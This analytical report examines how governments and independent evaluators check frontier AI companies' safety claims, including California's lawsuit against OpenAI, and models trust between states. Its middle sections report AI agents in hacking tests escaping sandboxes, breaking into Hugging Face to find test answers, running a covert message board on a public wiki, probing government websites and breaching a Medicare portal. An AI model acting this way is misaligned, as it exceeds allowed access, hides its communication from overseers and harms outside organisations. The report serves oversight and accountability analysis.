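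According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A short delay makes sense if the finding would help an attacker. But if OpenAI released a model during the delay, officials would learn of the problem too late to object to the release.

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely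 and say which of them depended on evidence that readers would not see.

Readers did not have to trust METR as much earlier in the year. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. If companies become more secretive as their models improve, officials may get detailed evidence about the less dangerous models but only a verdict on the more dangerous ones.

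### What outsiders have found

METR's access has already revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

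Neither version was false. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But "not yet" would have reassured a reader who did not know how close the estimate was, and only someone with both versions could have noticed the problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. METR also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

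Outsiders can also find flaws that a company has not noticed. METR's *Updates* page describes two exercises, each three weeks long. In one, a METR employee tested Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. In the other, employees of METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both companies' systems.

### Who pays and who can end the arrangement

METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European Commission's AI Office. It secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it a lot of free access to their models.

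Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is still not independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify METR from examining Anthropic. Those rules are probably too strict for a field with so few experts, many of whom have worked or lived with each other. But the objection is a reason for officials to want more than one evaluator.

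Gyges' other, more serious objection is to Anthropic's comparison of embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot send its examiner away, but Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. OpenAI has more control over its assessors, since it approves Transluce's staff and decides on further access. Under these terms, Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or the safety committee, but not to a regulator.

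Goodfire is closer to a contractor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, so it may value its independence. Even so, an official should probably treat its work as help for OpenAI rather than as an audit.

### The Gujarat experiment

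Economists have tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 of these factories. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

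The researchers moved about half of the factories, chosen at random, to a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The remaining factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

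The old system had produced almost worthless reports. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when only 41% did. They typically reported readings just below the limit. A factory with a clean report had at most a 44% chance of complying, compared with 41% for factories overall.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful only under the new one, so their incentives mattered more than their characters. The factories' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between factories, and it fell most at the dirtiest ones.

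### Which features would work for AI

The September 2026 White House Accord lets each company choose its own auditor, as Gujarat did before the experiment. This similarity is a good reason to expect flattering audits, but it doesn't show that Gujarat's reforms would work unchanged under the Accord. The researchers introduced the reforms together, so their results don't show how much randomly assigning auditors would achieve without the fixed fee or the repeated measurements.

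Random assignment needs a large pool of auditors who can do the same job. Any competent engineer can measure soot, but an expert on biological weapons cannot replace someone who studies how models deceive. Anthropic and OpenAI also share an evaluator, METR. Officials could still choose at random which of a company's claims an evaluator checks. If a system card contains 200 claims and the company doesn't know which 20 the evaluator will check, it has a reason to get all of them right.

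Paying auditors from a central fund would be easier. New York already plans to charge large developers for its oversight office, and a similar charge could pay for audits. But METR doesn't take Anthropic's money now. It needs access from Anthropic, which a fund cannot provide. A law requiring the company to grant that access would make an evaluator more independent than a fund would.

Some claims about AI can be checked by repeating a measurement. AISI and Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra separately, and both found it much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. Once someone has built such a test, repeating it can be cheap. Astra's attacks on AISI's hardest network had a median cost of $168. The second tester would need to use the same version of the model, with the same safeguards and number of attempts. Otherwise, a different result might come from differences in how the tests were run.

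Many safety claims have no agreed measure. One claim Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted "subversion" during internal use. Apollo has to decide what counts as an attempt and then search a huge number of records for it. Anthropic did a similar search for cases like the four break-ins it had disclosed. It used Claude to review 9.2 million suspicious records and found no others of similar or worse severity. Another evaluator could repeat the search but might disagree about what counted as similar. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it.

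Gujarat's auditors could also read their instruments correctly once they had a reason to, but an AI auditor with perfect incentives may still be wrong if the model behaves better during tests than elsewhere. Independence makes an auditor more willing to report problems, but finding them depends on the quality of the tests.

The factories cleaned up because the regulator received the reports and could punish factories, including by closing them. The European Commission has similar powers over AI models, but the White House Accord doesn't even give American officials the right to see the audits.

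Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest feature of the Gujarat experiment to copy for AI. Auditors there earned a bonus for matching a second reading of the same chimney. For a claim such as "no subversion", the second reading would be another evaluator's judgement, so the bonus would encourage auditors to predict their colleagues' conclusions. Officials could begin by paying for accuracy only on claims that someone can retest, such as a model's score on a hacking exercise.

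## Cases in which governments disputed what a company had said

Since 2025, politicians and officials on three continents have questioned what Google, OpenAI or Anthropic said about the safety of their models. By early December 2026, no court or regulator had ruled on any of these disputes, though the companies had admitted some of the underlying facts.

### Google and the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

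Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it "experimental", and within days let anyone with a free account use it. At the Seoul summit the year before, Google had promised to assess the risks of its frontier models and tell the public how it was doing so. On 16 April it published a short model card, which summarized the model's abilities and tests, and it published a fuller report on 28 April.

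In August 2025, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. The letter was organised by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. The lawmakers objected that Google had let the public use the model for weeks before explaining how it had tested it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined the model, but acknowledged that AISI had received it only after the March release.

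Google and the lawmakers disagreed about what counts as a release. In April 2025, a Google manager had told the news site TechCrunch that the company would publish its safety information when the model left the experimental stage, which happened in June. The fuller report was therefore seven weeks early by Google's definition but 34 days late by the lawmakers'. The Seoul text could not settle the dispute because it sets no date for publishing information about a particular model.

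A British official who expected to see test results before the public could use the model would have been wrong, even if Google believed it was keeping its promise. The lawmakers had no power to compel Google, but they asked it to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests.

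California's SB 53 has since defined deployment as making a model available to others for use, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could still call a release "experimental" and argue that it was collecting feedback. That argument would be hard to maintain once millions of people were using the model for ordinary work.

### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack

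Officials have disputed OpenAI's claims that it has its AI agents under control. According to the complaint from the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI repeatedly told the public before July 2026 that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure research environments, or sandboxes. OpenAI had also said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' activity went unmonitored. Even if accurate, that figure could have been falsely reassuring, because it may not have covered agents in training runs or hacking tests.

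In July OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with the usual filters switched off. The test ran in a sandbox whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, got online and broke into Hugging Face, where they looked for the answers to the test. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that investigated the attack with METR, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board.

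Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done it. Several of OpenAI's statements from that month look different in light of later disclosures.

| What OpenAI said in July 2026 | What emerged later |
|---|---|
| 21 July: its benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment" | August: agents had first reached the internet on 26 May, and a team had noticed some unauthorised access that month |
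| 21 July: its security team discovered the activity internally | November: California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face |
| 28 July: it had found no other activity as severe or as large in scale | November: California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times |

OpenAI's (2026) statement about isolation has proved the least accurate. Five weeks later, the company gave a much fuller account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By then it had established that agents had been using the package service to exchange messages since 12 May and to reach the internet since 26 May.

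OpenAI's staff had several chances to catch the problem before the Hugging Face breach. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it by 8 July and restarted its hacking tests, and the agents got back onto the internet the same day. OpenAI has since conceded that it could have prevented the breach by acting on earlier signals, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

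These dates do not prove that anyone lied. OpenAI says that one team saw unauthorised internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Whoever wrote "highly isolated" may have believed it while a colleague had evidence against it. A large company can make a false statement this way without any employee being dishonest. Courts often treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company, so the explanation may help OpenAI's reputation more than its legal defence.

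Accounts also conflict over who discovered the loss of control. OpenAI said in August that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about unusual use of credentials, and that its investigators linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and then notified the company. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI claims to have become aware only after Hugging Face told it. Depending on which account is right, OpenAI's monitoring either caught the activity more than a week too late or did not catch it at all. Dated messages between the two companies would probably settle the point.

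The investigation by METR and Redwood Research, for which OpenAI provided more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, supports OpenAI's account of the agents' behaviour. But the investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). It therefore cannot establish what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, which matters most in deciding whether the company's assurances were misleading when it made them.

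On 3 August, before OpenAI had published its findings, the attorneys general of 15 states sent a letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of evidence, including records of any earlier intrusion and of employees' concerns about testing. They also demanded that it protect whistleblowers and stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that such tests were safe to run.

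The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including consumer-protection laws. Their evidence came mainly from press reports and from what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published, so they could describe the attack in detail but knew little about what OpenAI's managers had known. Three weeks later, one of the 15, Alabama's attorney general, issued a subpoena, which he announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

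### What outside researchers found

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

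Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had used the wiki as a private message board for about two months. Anyone can edit DseWiki, so the agents did not need to break in. OpenAI's July claim to have found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack may therefore have been accurate. But an official who read that claim would also have wanted to know that agents had set up a message board on somebody else's website, because this bore directly on whether the problem was confined to one test. If OpenAI already knew about the wiki on 28 July, it left that fact out.

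Alex Bores, the New York State Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union, and whether this proved that voluntary requirements were not enough. His question is not evidence that OpenAI did this, but a company has an obvious reason to respond first to the authority that can fine it.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and with US Census Bureau data. It said it had found no use of SEC credentials and no access to non-public information. The same day Transluce said it had found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website. The department found no evidence that the site was affected (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with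 US government websites*).

Transluce worked from two public services and did not need OpenAI's records. One service scans web addresses for security threats, and the other is a Portuguese archive that saves copies of web pages. The agents had used the archive to send requests to other sites and retrieve data, which left a public record of their requests. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) described two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts, one targeting the Education Department's civil rights data and the other targeting Library and Archives Canada.

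The researchers also found agents probing sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states, sometimes in breach of the sites' rules. They found no case in which an agent obtained information that was not already public. This partly supports OpenAI's account, since the researchers could have embarrassed the company but found nothing worse than failed attempts. However, their findings cover only activity that passed through the two services.

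Attribution is the weakest part of Transluce's evidence. Transluce told Huamani and Burke that some of the activity was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". An archive records requests, but not always who made them. OpenAI could settle many of these cases by comparing the requests with its own logs, but that would mean relying on OpenAI again. A regulator with the power to demand the logs could do the comparison itself.

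The two September disclosures are not wholly independent either. Transluce had alerted OpenAI to some of its data before either published, so OpenAI may have disclosed more than it otherwise would have. Two months later, Transluce became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, with limits on what it can publish.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit company in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. On the front page of the complaint, his office cites the Unfair Competition Law and the section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance, and does not cite SB 53.

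SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, but it did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. Nobody was killed or injured, the damage was not catastrophic, and the law excludes certain safety evaluations. That exclusion may not apply here, because it covers evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to make models hack. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if it met the law's narrow definition of an incident.

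The Unfair Competition Law also makes a false statement easier to punish. It bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove that a statement was fraudulent, the state has to show that it was likely to mislead the public, but not that OpenAI knew it was false. A sincere mistake is therefore not a defence, though it might be one under SB 53.

The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's $1 million, but a court can find many violations if a company repeats a misleading claim to many people. The maximum for 100,000 violations would be $250 million, though a court could set the penalty much lower.

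#### Misleading statements and public nuisance

In the deception claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured people that its sandboxes were secure and its monitoring robust, while it failed to follow its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. OpenAI's admissions about May and June support part of this. The state will also need to identify specific statements and show that they were misleading when OpenAI made them. A claim in March that the sandboxes were secure would be easier to defend than the same claim in June, after staff had seen agents on the internet.

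A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with the rights or safety of a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing puts critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Even if a judge found all of OpenAI's statements accurate, the state could win this claim by proving that the tests themselves were unreasonably dangerous.

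California has used nuisance law against modern products before. In 2017 a state appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. That paint was already on people's walls, whereas much of the harm Bonta fears, such as an attack on a power grid, has not happened. He will have to persuade the court that the risk is serious enough to count as a nuisance now.

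#### The figure of more than 80

Bonta says OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by the middle of that month. If both counts are right and measure the same thing, OpenAI had published fewer than a quarter of the cases.

They may not measure the same thing. "Lost control" is the state's wording, and it could cover events of very different severity. The day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it reported that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An escape like that and a break-in lasting several days might each count as one loss of control.

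The figure also doesn't show how many comparable tests OpenAI ran. OpenAI would have lost control in 0.008% of tests if it ran a million, but in 8% if it ran a thousand. The rate would help an official judge whether OpenAI's containment generally works. Officials would also need the total number of incidents and the severity of each, because a low rate would not make the worst incidents any less harmful.

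Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation that OpenAI repeatedly obstructed the state's investigations.

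The alleged obstruction is somewhat at odds with the alleged admission, since OpenAI apparently volunteered or conceded the most damaging number in the case. It may have given the total and withheld the details. A company can have legitimate reasons to do this, because a list of 80 successful escapes could help an attacker or expose the organisations that its agents entered. But it could ask a court to keep the list confidential, so those reasons would not justify withholding it from the attorney general altogether.

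#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab had identified. He told Boone that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for identifying misbehaviour. He said it had also engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

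The point about other labs somewhat weakens the nuisance claim, because a court may hesitate to call OpenAI's conduct unreasonable if every careful developer has the same difficulty. It does not answer the deception claim, because a company that tells the public its sandbox is secure can mislead people whether or not its competitors' sandboxes are secure. Pusateri's claim of constructive engagement contradicts Bonta's claim of stonewalling, and a judge should be able to decide which description is fairer from the subpoenas and OpenAI's replies to them.

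Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state is seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title refers to civil penalties, which punish a company and do not compensate its victims. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim for compensation.

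The case could also affect how much California trusts the arrangement it negotiated with OpenAI in 2025. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions to the California and Delaware attorneys general in that arrangement. OpenAI says the nonprofit's safety committee oversaw the company's review of the attack. Evidence from the lawsuit might show what the committee had heard about the escapes in May and June, and whether its members had asked about them.

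Nearly a year after SB 53 took effect, the best-known accusation of violating it is still the one the Midas Project made about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project is a watchdog group with no power to enforce the law.

### Anthropic's tests that were not offline

Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its Claude models had reached the systems of three outside organisations during tests that its staff believed were offline. It discovered this by reviewing its own records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. By the end of September, it had publicly reported four such cases.

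This looks like a sincere error. Anthropic had little to gain by running a hacking test on the open internet and calling it offline, and it reported the cases when no outsider seemed about to expose them. But a company that had suspected the problem for months might also have come forward that summer because it expected someone to start looking after OpenAI's disclosure. Records from before July would distinguish between these explanations. For example, a message from an engineer asking why a supposedly offline test was contacting outside servers would be strong evidence against sincerity.

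If the mistake was honest, a penalty for lying or a whistleblower law would not have exposed it, but a simple technical check might have, such as trying to open an outside website from within the test environment.

OpenAI's sandbox would probably have passed the same check. It had no direct connection, and the agents escaped by finding an unknown flaw. To find that flaw first, a tester would have needed to attack the sandbox with skills close to those of the models inside it. Anthropic had some warning of this difficulty. KQED reports that in April a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, and then built its own route to the wider internet.

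A competitor's disclosure therefore led Anthropic to failures that its own routine checks had missed. This gives governments a reason to circulate incident reports quickly among developers, who can use one company's account of a failure to decide what to search for. It also suggests that officials should ask every developer follow-up questions after one reports an incident. In July KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures, and that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others might have had them without disclosing them. Meta has since disclosed test incidents.

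### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Bonta apparently counts this breach among the attacks in his complaint, which mentions "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information".

Meanwhile, on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber agency, published advice about the Hugging Face attack. Like OpenAI, it described the incident as the result of a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. SBS, the broadcaster, reported in *'Literally terrifying'* that there was "no evidence" that OpenAI's or Anthropic's models had been used in Australian cyberattacks. That was a fair description of the evidence public at the time, but an agent had already entered an Australian government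 system the month before.

OpenAI wrote on 28 July that its review was continuing and that it would notify the owners of affected services. Even if nobody said anything false, OpenAI may have misled Australia, depending largely on when its investigators found the breach. The company gave notice soon afterwards if they found it in early September, but if they found it in July, it left the Australian government without information about its own health system for weeks, when officials could have been looking for damage and closing the weakness.

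Data breach laws do not help much in such a case, because they generally require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, and an agency cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. The developer may have a complete record of what its agent did, but these laws generally do not require it to report the intrusion. KQED found no rule in force that requires AI developers to publicly disclose attacks by their own models, although California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches.

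Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct effects of the OpenAI breach were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By November his government was planning a crackdown on AI, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The three-month delay before the government found out may have done OpenAI more political harm than the breach itself, because a government is more likely to accept an unforeseen failure in a complex system than to accept learning about it late.

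The case also shows a limit on what other governments gain from American or European disclosure rules. A report to California's emergency office would not automatically reach the Australian government, which would have depended on OpenAI to contact it directly, on an official abroad to pass on the warning, or on a researcher who happened to find the traces.

### Investigations by the FTC and the European Commission

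The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, confirmed an investigation and issued demands for documents in October 2026. The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential. Its confirmation is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

The FTC's test for deception resembles California's. A statement or omission is deceptive if it would be likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and the FTC does not have to prove an intention to deceive. A claim about internal testing may be harder to connect to a consumer's decision than a claim about a chatbot's privacy. The connection would be clearer for a business customer that chose a developer because of its security record than for someone using a free chatbot to plan a holiday.

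Demands for documents can uncover facts that outsiders couldn't find by searching. Transluce could find out which government websites the agents had contacted, but only internal messages could show which employees knew, when they found out, and whether anyone warned the people writing public statements. Those facts determine whether a false assurance was a lie, an avoidable mistake or an honest mistake.

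The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Press reports in early December suggested it could open formal proceedings against the companies that month or in January. The AI Act's duties to report serious incidents and secure models may not apply to a model still in testing. That depends on how the Commission and the courts interpret the Act's exemption for research.

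The Commission can ask two competitors the same questions and compare their answers. If Anthropic describes a check that would have caught OpenAI's problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. If neither company can describe one, that supports Pusateri's argument that the whole industry faces the same challenge. The Commission can also penalise a company simply for giving an incomplete answer, so the companies have more reason to be thorough than when they answer a letter from a member of Congress.

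Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, has called for a law requiring developers to publish agents' traces, the records of what engineers asked for and what the agents then did. Outsiders could use them to check a company's account of an incident in detail. But traces could also contain stolen passwords and working instructions for an attack, so a regulator would probably have to receive them privately first and decide what to release.

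### How the errors came to light

Most of the known incidents surfaced because agents left traces on systems their developer did not control. Hugging Face had its own security logs, DseWiki kept its edit history even after someone deleted the pages, and the Portuguese archive recorded the requests that passed through it. Outsiders would have found no traces of an agent that acted only within its developer's own network. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's internal research clusters that July, and the public knows only because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

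Official powers contributed less to discovering problems, at least at first. The attorneys general, the FTC and the Commission all began asking questions after somebody else had exposed a problem, but they then obtained facts that the traces could not supply. If Bonta's account is right, his investigation produced the figure of more than 80, which no outside researcher could have calculated.

These cases do not establish how often companies' statements about safety are wrong. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* illustrates why this is hard to measure. It includes 21 company-disclosed incidents from recent Anthropic system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have documented more of its incidents, so the higher count does not necessarily mean that its models misbehaved more often. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report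 or did not catch.

Two separate searches can give a better estimate of the total number of incidents than one. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking the fish they catch, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Suppose a developer's own review lists 80 incidents, and outside researchers working independently find 10. If 8 of those 10 are on the developer's list, the list probably contains about 80% of all incidents, and the total is about 100. If only 2 are on it, the list probably contains about 20%, and the total is nearer 400.

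The estimate would probably be too low, because conspicuous incidents are easier for both groups to find, which makes their lists overlap more than they would by chance. It would still give officials a number, which they don't have now. To make the comparison, they would need the developer's complete list of individual incidents, which Bonta says OpenAI has refused to hand over.

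## How misleading statements could affect cooperation between states

A government may be willing to restrain its own AI developers only if it believes that other governments are restraining theirs. Much of what it knows about foreign developers comes from the companies themselves, often through their home governments. If the companies' statements are misleading, two states could race to develop AI when both would have preferred restraint, or one could restrain its developers while the other does not.

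An American developer might falsely tell the US government that it has stopped training a dangerous kind of model, and American diplomats might repeat this to Chinese officials. The officials would be equally misinformed whether the diplomats believed the claim or knew it was false. Once they find out, though, they should respond differently to an honest mistake than to deception by the United States. Closer American supervision of developers could prevent another honest mistake, but it would not stop diplomats who were willing to pass on a lie. In that case, China would need its own way of checking.

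Other states will find it hard to tell whether a government that repeated a company's lie was deceived or knew the truth, because a government that knew has every reason to say it was deceived. Its willingness to take the company to court is some evidence, since a government that knew would be reluctant to start a case in which managers could reveal what they had told officials. A government can also avoid learning the truth. The White House Accord gives American officials no right to see the companies' audits, so diplomats could sincerely repeat a claim that an audit had contradicted.

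### An assurance game

Game theorists use the assurance game to study parties that want to cooperate but fear doing so alone. Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their developers or let them race. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, and the other state's values mirror them.

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 4 | 0 |
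| This state races | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford used to describe companies, cutting corners is the best choice whatever the rival does, so learning about the rival doesn't change it. In the assurance game, each state does best by matching the other, so learning about the other state can change its best choice. If p is the probability that the other state will restrain its developers, restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is at least as good when p is 2/3 or more.

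Suppose a state will restrain its own AI developers only if it sees at least a two-thirds probability that another state's leading developer is holding back. It puts that probability at 0.6, so it plans to race. The other developer then reports that it is holding back. Developers that are holding back always report it, and half of those that aren't would falsely report the same. The report raises the probability to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 0.75, so the state restrains its own developers. But if 90% of developers that aren't holding back would make the false report, the probability rises only to 0.625, and the state races. Cooperation fails if more than 75% of them would lie.

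In the 90% case, the state races even if the report is true. An honest developer's country then loses the benefits of joint restraint because other developers in the same position would have lied. In the 50% case, the state cooperates, but one report in four is false. A state that believes a false report restrains alone and gets 0 instead of the 2 it could have had by racing.

A government's own promise to hold back may not help. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in a game like this, even a player who intends to race wants the other to hold back, because the racing player gets 3 if the other holds back and 2 if the other races. A government in this position would promise restraint whatever it intended, so the other government can't infer its intentions from the promise.

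False statements can also lead a government to race even if it never believed them. Suppose Washington knows that American developers have stopped, and thinks China would stop too if it believed this. If American companies have misled people often enough, Washington should expect China to dismiss the news and race, in which case Washington's best response is to race as well.

States need less trust to agree to smaller steps. If holding back alone were worth 1.5 instead of 0, perhaps because the pause lasts only a few weeks, holding back would be worthwhile at any probability above 1/3. Two states that distrust each other's companies might therefore agree to a short delay before release, but not to a long halt.

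All of this assumes both states prefer joint restraint to winning, but Trump may not. Rugaber and colleagues reported that on the day he signed the accord, he portrayed AI as a race with a winner, a loser and no "second place". If a government values racing ahead of a restrained rival at 5 instead of 3, it will race even when it is certain the rival is holding back. More honest companies would not change its decision, though a large enough penalty might.

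### Two precedents from arms control

States have previously made false declarations about nuclear and biological weapons, with very different consequences. Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks states' nuclear declarations. Its inspectors concentrated on the material and sites that Iraq had declared. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had regularly inspected.

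Governments responded by strengthening inspections. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which binds only states that choose to adopt it. Those states must declare much more, including some research and the manufacture of certain equipment, give inspectors short-notice access to more places, and let them take environmental samples that can reveal traces of nuclear material.

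The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, but many fail to submit them, and no official body verifies them. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme while it was a member. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, finally acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

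That exposure did not lead to an inspection system. The United States, Britain and Russia agreed in 1992 to visit each other's biological sites, but the visits stopped within a few years. From 1995 to 2001, the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk.

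The assurance game helps explain why exposure strengthened one regime and not the other. Exposure alone reduces trust. If states learn that 90% of unrestrained developers would lie, when they had thought it was 50%, the probability that a developer reporting restraint is telling the truth falls from 0.75 to 0.625, and both states race unless they add inspections. If inspections catch half the lies, only 45% of unrestrained developers lie undetected, and the probability rises to about 0.77, higher than before the exposure.

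Whether states add inspections after a violation depends partly on who cheated. Iraq had lost a war and could not refuse inspectors, and the IAEA already existed, so governments could give it more powers. The Soviet Union was a superpower, and Russia inherited its permanent seat on the UN Security Council, so it could veto any attempt to punish it. The decision also depends on how much physical evidence a violation leaves. A uranium plant needs unusual equipment and leaves traces, whereas a biological weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory.

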